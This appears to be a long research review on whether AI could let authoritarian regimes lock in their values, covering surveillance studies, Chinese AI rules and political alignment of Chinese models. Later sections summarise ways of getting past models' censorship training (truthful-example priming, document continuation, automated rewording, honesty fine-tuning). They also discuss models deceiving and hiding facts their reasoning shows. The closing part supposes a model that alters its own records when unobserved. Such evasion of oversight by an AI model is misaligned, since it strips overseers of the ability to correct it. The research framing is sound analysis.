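A doctrine does not depend on any particular ruler, so succession is fairly easy if AI systems check each leader's decisions against the doctrine and refuse those that violate it. Applying the doctrine to new situations is much harder. A state founded on the rule of the working class, for example, would have to decide what that means once machines do nearly all the work. Its founders left no answer, and sincere followers could defend several. The regime could train an AI system on the founders' writings and treat its answers as final, but this would lock in one system's interpretation, which might depend on small details of the training. The regime would also lose the freedom to reinterpret its doctrine, which Deng used to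 bring in market reforms under a party that still honoured Mao.

If a regime made a party's rule permanent instead, AI systems would obey whoever the party chose under its own rules. Those leaders could respond to new situations however they liked and hold very different values from their predecessors. The regime would last without locking in its values, unless the party also used AI to select and shape its future members. A disputed succession would be especially dangerous. If two factions each claimed to be the legitimate central committee, the AI systems that controlled the army would have to obey one of them, and whoever had written the rule for such cases might already have decided which.

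One person's wishes are easiest for AI systems to follow while that person is alive to clarify them. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, uploading his mind to a computer or training an AI system to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

This may underestimate how much a dictator's goals concern himself. Stalin wanted to rule personally, and a thousand copies of him with the same ambition would not necessarily agree on which of them should. Since Stalin had many of his own comrades shot, his copies might also be quick to suspect each other. A regime could avoid the rivalry by building systems that serve the original's wishes and have no ambitions of their own. It would then have to decide whether to follow the wishes he had at forty, those he had at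 seventy, or those he would have had after another century of experience.

### Can a system learn without changing its values?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age as people do, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots". Hanson thinks people who expect AI to be different imagine that it will keep its values in a separate module, and he sees many good reasons to doubt that it will.

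Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on an AI keeping its goals in a separate module. If it did keep them there, a regime could protect the file that held the goals and let the rest of the system learn. But they note that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI is similar, new experiences could sometimes shift its values, and the regime would have to rely on resets, tests and votes. Hanson's examples do not rule out lock-in by these methods, because no firm or nation has ever been able to restore its founders from a backup.

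The safeguards can also make AI systems less adaptable. The more often a regime resets its systems, the less they can learn from experience, and a system that never learns may handle a changing world badly. A government with no rivals could probably get by while being slow and rigid, but one that had to keep up with other countries' AI would be under pressure to let its systems learn for longer and accept more drift. Assuming that a regime can control drift therefore partly depends on assuming that it is dominant.

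### Would rulers want to bind themselves?

A ruler who set up AI systems to enforce a fixed constitution could not later overrule it, even after discovering a mistake in it. Autocrats usually try to escape such limits. In 2018, for example, China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might later give up power or reflect deeply on his values.

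A ruler can avoid the dilemma by binding everyone except himself. He may also never make a deliberate choice about the distant future. A government that only ever planned for the next ten or twenty years could become permanent by securing itself for longer and longer periods, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If medicine could extend life indefinitely, self-interest would give a ruler a reason to hold on to power even if he did not care what happened after his death.

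MacAskill also points to how often rulers have tried to impose a creed. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The campaign killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass a few years later. Both cases support MacAskill's claim that rulers want lock-in, but Mary's also shows how much they would need from AI to achieve it.

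In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky discusses another reason to expect lock-in. A society that rejects lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it permanent. If each generation had a 5% chance of choosing lock-in and no later generation could undo the choice, the chance of lock-in within 50 generations would be 92%. This assumes that the 5% stays constant, but a society that saw the danger could try to lower it, for example by making sure that no single office could command all of its AI systems.

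### Would reflection lead regimes to the same values?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that rulers with very capable AI advisers and unlimited time to think would all come to see what is truly good and want to bring it about. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this would happen, even under a global dictatorship. If it did, it would matter much less which regime fixed its values, provided that the regime did so after this reflection.

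One reason for their doubt is that people may not want to act on open-ended reflection. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A dictator could do the same with AI. MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on having to justify oneself to opponents, which a dictator does not have to do.

They also argue that if there are objective moral truths, these might strike most people as strange or even alien, and a ruler could learn them without being moved to act on them. If there are no such truths, they see little reason to expect people who start from different values and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who came to care only about maximising happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. People may seem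 to agree today partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, and that agreement could break down once everyone has plenty of both.

The spread of democratic values over the past two centuries may not be evidence for convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that modern values might have been much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They also suggest that liberal values may have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the trend could stop when human labour loses its economic value.

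### What if no one becomes dominant?

Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He argues that technology could remove many sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor everything. As an extreme example, he describes a virtual world of digital people (minds that run on computers), programmed by its rulers to reset whenever any key feature changes. But he sees no particular reason why technology would stop governments from attacking each other. As long as they can, a government cannot guarantee that its values last just by controlling its own society.

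He gives several ways military competition might nevertheless end. The first developer of AI that automates science could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress and dominate everyone else. The major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone, or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first requires one dominant power. MacAskill similarly argues that a country could lock in its values within its own borders indefinitely if it held on to a stable share of global power.

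Hanson is sceptical that one power will take over. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to supporting MacAskill's prediction is a single AI system very quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. He expects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. That would be a serious objection to the claim that a regime could fix its values forever, but it does little to allay concern about the next ten thousand years.

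Some critics think that advanced AI would weaken authoritarian states long before they could dominate anyone. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that threats and punishment do not work on autonomous AI agents, that the technology spreads easily across borders, and that a regime would face growing numbers of citizens whom AI had made redundant. The argument about redundant citizens is plausible for a regime that still relies on human soldiers and police. The claim that rulers will be unable to align their AI systems is much more contestable, but if it is correct, the argument for lock-in fails.

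If competition continues, Karnofsky expects one of two outcomes. The future might remain truly open, perhaps because people deliberately protected diversity. Or competition might determine which values survive, by favouring the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings until they populate most of the galaxy. In the second case, a regime that refused to adapt its doctrine would risk losing out to more adaptable rivals.

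## Does the AI already in use make authoritarian rule last longer?

In China, police purchases of facial recognition seem to have reduced local protest. But no study has shown that AI kept a regime in power longer than it would otherwise have lasted, and the technology is too recent to compare the lifespans of regimes with and without it. Researchers have instead studied protest, censorship and policing. Their results are relevant to the risk of revolt but provide almost no evidence about plots by insiders, which have brought down more dictators than revolts have.

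### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The episodes come from a global database of news reports and include protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. From almost three million contracts, the paper identifies about 28,000 that police and other security agencies awarded to facial-recognition companies.

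Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using variation in the weather, which police departments do not choose. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether unrest also broke out in a given prefecture. Weather that favoured protest led to a smaller increase in unrest where police had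 already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of AI and cameras combined cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that better-run or more modern local governments simply have less unrest. But prefectures did not get facial recognition at random. Those that bought a lot of it may also have trained their police better or recruited more informers, which could account for part of the result.

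*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for an August 2026 conference, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. It found that cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The proposed explanation is that people can avoid a camera they can see, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The city-level result is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding that cameras need software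 to be effective.

These effects are too small to make a regime permanent. The regime in the earlier example had a 5% yearly risk of falling, one percentage point of it from revolt. If AI cut the risk of revolt by a quarter, as it did the effect of favourable weather, that regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from about 0.6% to about 0.8%. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

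The study did find a way the effect could grow. Companies that won a security contract in a place with recent unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including software for ordinary commercial customers. Government spending on repression was therefore helping to fund better AI, which the police could then buy.

### What protest counts miss

If AI were suppressing protest very effectively, one might expect less of it. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) counted 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in China in 2025, 44% more than the year before. Carrozza and colleagues cite the upward trend as a reason to doubt that digital control works as well as its reputation suggests. However, a slowing economy had left many companies unable to pay their workers, and protest might have risen even faster without the surveillance. Most of these protests were also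 about wages, housing or land, and people protesting over such issues are not usually trying to overthrow the government.

The count fell in 2026. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events in the second quarter, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February, China's internet regulator had ordered platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that this halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The third quarter had 948 events, 33% fewer than a year earlier, and *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the same explanation.

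The same problem could affect the studies of facial recognition. If the cities that bought the most AI also became better at hiding protests, reported protests would fall even if people protested just as often. Beraja and colleagues found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees. This makes hidden protests a less likely explanation for their results but does not rule it out.

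### Learning from people who censor themselves

Rulers want to stop their opponents from organising, but they also want to know how angry people are. People who are afraid to complain in public stop telling the government what is wrong, which is one reason some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that digital surveillance solves this problem by letting a ruler identify and punish committed opponents, instead of spending money on benefits to keep the whole population content.

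The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government punishes dissent, the more carefully people hide their opinions, and the less an AI system can learn from what they write. He calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested how well AI could learn to censor from Chinese social media data. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs its censors to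 work. Training on more of the same censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly, because people there used the kinds of language that Weibo users had learned to avoid.

A censor can therefore benefit from free speech in other countries. This benefit is limited, since the coded language people use on Weibo may not resemble anything on Twitter (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But large language models have probably weakened Yang's result since he first reported it. They learn from a vast range of text, much of it outside Chinese censors' control, and can recognise irony and allusion without thousands of labelled examples. TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 pieces of content for a language model to screen, with instructions to flag political satire and any historical analogy aimed at a current political figure.

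Better models do much less to reveal opinions that people never express. A government could have an excellent censor and still not know that most of its citizens would join a protest if they thought enough others would. Farrell cites East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring, where quiet discontent caught the regimes by surprise. A commenter on his post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 by relying on local officials and informants, so it may not need especially good data on public opinion. This objection is reasonable for ordinary years but may not hold in a crisis.

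Yang's dilemma hardly applies to facial recognition, because people can lie about their opinions but cannot easily change their faces, although they can wear masks. AI could therefore be good at identifying the people in a crowd while still being bad at predicting when the crowd will form.

### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe another difficulty, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold at which the police act. If the threshold is too high, the police will miss real opponents, but lowering it to catch more of them means harassing more innocent people, some of whom may turn against the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to alternate between tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash.

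They accept that AI helps when the police already know whom they are looking for. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 the Moscow police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests by using Sfera, a metro system that lets passengers pay with their faces. Some past protesters also said that the police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Such arrests require only a list of known protesters and a way to find them. It is much harder to pick out future opponents from millions of people who have never done anything suspicious.

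China's health codes are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, when rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Public anger about the controls grew. In October a protester hung banners denouncing the "dictator" from Beijing's Sitong Bridge, and in November the white paper protests spread to several cities. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its restrictions, then detained or pressured some of the protesters.

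This case is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma than it may seem. Officials in Henan deliberately gave false codes to people they knew were not infected, which is abuse of a working system rather than a statistical error from a badly set threshold. Three years of lockdowns might also have caused protests even if enforced with paper passes, and their economic cost gave the government another reason to end them. The case does show that extensive surveillance failed to prevent protests in many cities at once, though the regime survived them.

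Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras after the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 to identify women who broke the law on covering their hair. Many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the country's largest protests since 1979. The cameras were meant to enforce a dress code, so it would be unfair to judge them by their failure to stop an uprising. But the regime still depended on men who were willing to shoot protesters. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

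Surveillance also works partly because people believe that someone may be watching, even when nobody is. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people comply with everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk. If so, studies of newly installed systems will tend to overestimate how much those systems help a regime in the long run.

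### Can better AI reduce the false alarms?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot solve the dilemma, mainly because real threats are so rare. They imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, of whom only ten are real threats. If "99% accurate" means that it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it will flag nearly all the threats, but also about 10,000 other people. Only about one flag in a thousand will be right.

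They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". This is true of a single test with fixed accuracy, but a regime can test more than once. If it retested everyone it had flagged, using an equally accurate test that made its mistakes independently, about 100 innocent people would remain flagged, and 9% of those still flagged would be real threats. A third independent test would leave about one innocent person and raise the share to 91%. Each such test multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a real threat by 99.

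Independent tests are hard to get. Every system may flag a woman who phones a dissident every week, even if the dissident is her brother. The right-hand columns of the table show the results if 10% of the innocent people flagged by the first test are also flagged by every later test for reasons like this.

| Tests passed | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged, independent errors | Share of flags that are right | Innocent people still flagged, 10% shared errors | Share of flags that are right |
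|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% | 1,001 | 1.0% |

If 10% of the false alarms occur on every test, a third test adds almost nothing. Even at 1%, three tests would bring the share of correct flags to only 9%. Running three models on the same messages would probably not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. A regime would do better to gather new kinds of evidence, such as bank records, travel history or an informer's report on what the person says in private.

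A better first test would also help. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms and half of all flags would be right. But the regime would find it very hard to tell whether a test was that good. It has few confirmed opponents to try the test on, and if the police detain everyone the system flags, they may never learn which of them would have done nothing.

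Some regimes may not mind the false alarms. Sania and colleagues report that in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that monitors Uyghurs in Xinjiang, simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions determined whom the authorities marked for detention. They add that inaccurate decisions made mass detention easier. A government prepared to punish a whole minority has little need to distinguish between individuals within it. The calibration dilemma is more serious when the system wrongly flags officials, soldiers or members of the majority, because the regime needs their support.

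### What cheap AI agents would change

Someone has to investigate the people a system flags, and Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that these human checks take away much of the speed and scale that made AI attractive. Their 99% accurate test would flag about 14 million people if applied to China's population of 1.4 billion. If each case took an investigator a week, clearing them all in a year would require about 280,000 investigators.

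AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, could do much of this work. An agent could read years of a suspect's messages, compare them with travel and payment records, and write a report for a police officer. It could also pose as a sympathiser and start a conversation online. Computing power, rather than the number of trained police, would then limit second and third checks. Agents could also keep up better with new slang and coded language, which people invent faster than a bureaucracy can update a list of banned words.

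Governments seem to be moving in this direction. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that had misused its Claude models. Hong Kong has announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain", which Human Rights in China regards as part of the same trend. Neither development shows how well agents would investigate a whole population.

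AI agents would still depend on the evidence they could reach. If people left their phones at home and talked in person, the agents would have nothing to read, and the regime would need human informers. Agents also could not tell from a person's past what she would do in a situation she had never faced, such as seeing half her neighbours marching in protest.

Local officials would also still have reasons to distort the data. They may leave protests out of their reports when Beijing demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Agents working for the central government might catch some of this by comparing the reports with satellite images, hospital records or complaints from the public, but officials would then have a reason to tamper with those sources too. Anastasopoulos and Lian are probably right that some errors will always remain, but they give no good reason to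 think the errors will stay as common as they are now.

### The same features in democracies

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in six countries: the platform in Xinjiang, Moscow's Sfera, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, a number-plate camera network in the United States, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, looking for features that enable authoritarian practices. They expected these features to vary significantly with regime type.

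Researchers found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, including police use of data that other agencies had collected for ordinary administration, gaps in the law, and human checks that were mostly a formality. American police officers, for instance, have to give a reason when they search the number-plate database of the company Flock Safety, but they often enter one too vague for anyone to audit the search. Investigative reports found that Israeli analysts spent only about 20 seconds checking each target proposed by Lavender, a military AI system.

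This is good evidence that a democracy can build tools that an authoritarian government would find useful, but much weaker evidence that the type of regime makes no difference to how a government uses them. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for future work. They chose only six very different systems and relied on public sources in English. One of their cases suggests that restraints can matter. Amsterdam's officials scrapped the welfare-fraud model after audits found it was biased and trials showed it performed worse than the existing method. It was the only one of the six systems that the authorities had formally dismantled.

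## Can a regime make an AI system hold the values it prescribes?

Chinese developers have trained their models to refuse many political requests and to give the official line on others. Value lock-in would require much more, because a regime that wanted AI to enforce its values would need systems that act on those values even when nobody is checking. The main studies of Chinese models, however, measure how they answer users.

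### What China's rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures mostly list what a model must not produce, such as incitement to subversion or separatism and anything that harms the nation's image, and do not explain how it should apply these values.

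A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If the provider discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model, for example by training it further, and report the problem. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025.

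More recent rules add to these duties. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a label. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the amendment added an article on AI, which calls for stronger ethical governance and security supervision but sets no detailed obligations. Rules for AI services that imitate human interaction came into force in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

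The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore seem not to cover models that the army or a ministry uses only internally, although these matter most for lock-in.

### How a developer complies

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, turns these demands into procedures. It lists 31 types of risk, eight of which it classes as violations of core socialist values.

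Compliance starts with the training data. A developer samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer then filters the collected data with keywords, manual spot checks and classifiers (models that sort content into categories).

The developer also trains the model on examples that people have labelled for safety, and uses test questions to find and correct bad answers. The test bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. This requirement covers the model's raw output, so a developer cannot meet it just by adding a filter to a model that produces forbidden answers.

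Developers have to train a model to give acceptable answers as well as refusals, because a model that refused everything political would not meet the standard. The standard calls for at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia, reports that the limit on wrongly refusing harmless questions is 5%.

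Once the service is running, the provider screens user input and may suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Providers can tighten their checks when the government asks. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot strengthened their review of training data and output during a national campaign, though the campaign's stated targets were false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

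### Refusing political requests

In a 2026 study that CEIAS summarises, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 politically sensitive questions. Chinese models refused to answer between 30% and 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Western models.

A high refusal rate might only mean that a model is cautious. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They made three versions of each, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

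| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. It refused the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

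The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people and 33% of requests to help express an opinion. They refused requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (54%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (42%). This may reflect the party's distrust of any movement it does not run, or developers' caution about a risky subject. Earlier research on Chinese social media also found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But human censors left much of the criticism up, which helped rulers learn about public grievances. Rulers learn less about those grievances when models refuse to help people write criticism.

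Three of the four Chinese models could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of acting on them, these models correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Their refusals therefore seem to come from a broad rule about what to avoid rather than an inability to recognise what threatens the regime.

These results do not show that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared how much more often each group of models refused political requests than other harmful ones, and found no statistically significant difference.

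### Giving the official line

Users may not notice when a fluent answer replaces the facts, though they can see a refusal. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers from nine open-weight models that can interpret images. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that advanced the official narrative rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%.

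This trend comes from a single company, and the newer models were also larger. The AI judges that scored the answers missed more than half of the official framing that human experts identified, so the true rates may be higher, though the experts often disagreed with each other. Chinese models gave the official line more often than the two non-Chinese ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

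The official line can also appear in answers to questions that have little to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China displaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. An official trying to improve China's image would probably have answered the question first, so the models seem to have learned to produce approved phrases when certain topics come up rather than to pursue the party's interests. However, CEIAS ran each question only once in each language, had Claude score the answers, and reached the models through an outside service that may have added its own instructions.

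Some of the language effect may come from the training data rather than deliberate political training. GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to research reported in Fortune (Osmonbekov, 2026). The same article describes a Nature study that found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence answers about China. A government that controls much of what people publish in a language may therefore influence foreign models without controlling their developers.

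*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, looking for facts that the model left out of its final answers. DeepSeek returned an error or an empty response for only 12 topics, but the reasoning it wrote before answering often contained sensitive facts that the answer omitted or reworded. This mismatch was most pronounced when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. Political training had evidently changed the model's answers without erasing what it had learned. However, written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, so it cannot establish what the model values.

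### Acting on official values

A model that had taken on the official values would apply them even when nobody asked it a political question. For example, an AI agent managing a company's email might find plans for a strike and report them to the police, though nobody had told it to look for them. None of these studies tested for this kind of behaviour.

The closest evidence concerns computer code. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time, according to CEIAS. Politically sensitive context, such as a statement that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%. So political content can affect a model's work on an unrelated task. But this could be an accidental side effect of training, and it is hard to see which official value insecure code would serve. CrowdStrike also put the political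 context in the prompt, so the test did not show what the model would do with a sensitive subject it came across by itself.

The Chinese standard's tests would not show whether a model holds the prescribed values either, because they only sample its responses to questions. A developer could pass them without observing the model as an agent. In the simulated-fund experiments on goal drift, how well a model obeyed conflicting instructions was a poor guide to whether it would drift over a long task. Approved answers may be a similarly poor guide to what a model would do with authority over a police database.

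### Does censorship make models more deceptive?

Training a model to give false answers on some subjects might teach it to deceive on others, including when its developers ask about its own behaviour. If so, censorship would make it harder for a regime to align its AI systems even with the regime's own aims.

Chinese models sometimes give false answers when they have the information to give true ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answered correctly. When asked to judge these answers as if another model had written them, Qwen3 detected the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

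It is less clear that this habit spreads. Other experiments have shown that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, makes it plausible that the habit would spread too. But a model might also learn a rule that applies only to particular subjects, just as models learn not to explain how to make drugs while still answering other chemistry questions.

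The available comparisons do not support the hypothesis that training a model to censor makes it more deceptive in general. In LieCraft, a game in which AI agents have secret roles, every Chinese model tested deceived less skilfully than GPT-4o, which did worse than Claude 3.7. In a newer comparison of open-weight models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while two American models from OpenAI had rates of 47% and 59%. These comparisons are weak evidence because the models differ in much more than their political training. Skill at a game of deception is also a poor measure of how often a model will deceive its developers. A better test would be to train one of two identical copies of a model to censor, then compare how honestly the two report their mistakes on unrelated work.

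Casademunt and colleagues did not run that test, but they found that training Qwen3 to be honest on unrelated subjects made it more truthful about censored ones. If honesty can carry over between subjects, dishonesty might too. However, training on ordinary chat examples also made Qwen3 more truthful, which suggests that many kinds of further training weaken the censorship.

### Removing political training

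Honesty training removed much of the censorship in one small Qwen3 model. Over ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the true facts on average, and the retrained version 73%. The training examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have learned these facts.

Some methods of overcoming a model's censorship do not require retraining. Casademunt and colleagues showed models 16 factual questions with truthful answers before asking a sensitive one, or had them continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat. Both methods made large models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, considerably more truthful. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, making up to 64 attempts per request. In preliminary results, rewording overcame 74.5% of the refusals.

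None of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated all false answers. They chose questions that Qwen3 often got wrong but sometimes answered truthfully, so the results may not apply to subjects on which it never answered truthfully. They cite work by Rager and colleagues, who found that refusals in line with party policy persisted even in supposedly decensored models.

Political training can also at least partly survive distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. But Casademunt and colleagues found that a version distilled into Meta's Llama model made false statements much less often than the original, possibly because Llama was uncensored.

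A regime cannot lock in values that anyone with a copy of the weights can train away. If it publishes its models, people abroad can remove much of the political training, though most users will probably never try. A state that keeps its weights closed can decide who retrains them, test each new version and correct any answers it dislikes. But its values would last only as long as people or other AI systems kept enforcing them, and it is unclear whether a state could keep this up for centuries. It would also have to guard against its own engineers, since anyone allowed to strengthen the model's political training could also weaken it.

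A regime could make its censorship harder to undo by keeping forbidden facts out of the training data. Retraining the model on unrelated subjects could not then recover those facts, although someone with the weights could still teach them to the model. But the model would also be less useful to the regime. For example, a model used for censorship would struggle to recognise a coded reference to Tiananmen if it had never learned what happened there.

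## Are authoritarian states more likely to deploy misaligned AI?

Authoritarian states are probably somewhat more likely to deploy misaligned AI, because a warning about a misaligned system has less chance of reaching someone who will act on it. But the evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from how authoritarian governments have handled other kinds of bad news. The best-documented misaligned conduct so far involves models from American companies. Authoritarian rulers also have an unusually strong reason to fear an AI system they cannot control, and more power to stop a project they distrust.

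### How warnings get lost

Suppose an engineer at a state-directed developer finds that a model behaves well in tests but alters its own records when nobody seems to be checking. Her warning might have to pass through her manager, the company's leadership, a ministry and the ruler's personal staff. Each may have promised that the system would be ready on time and may expect to be blamed for a delay. If each has a 70% chance of passing the warning on, it reaches the ruler about 24% of the time (0.7^4).

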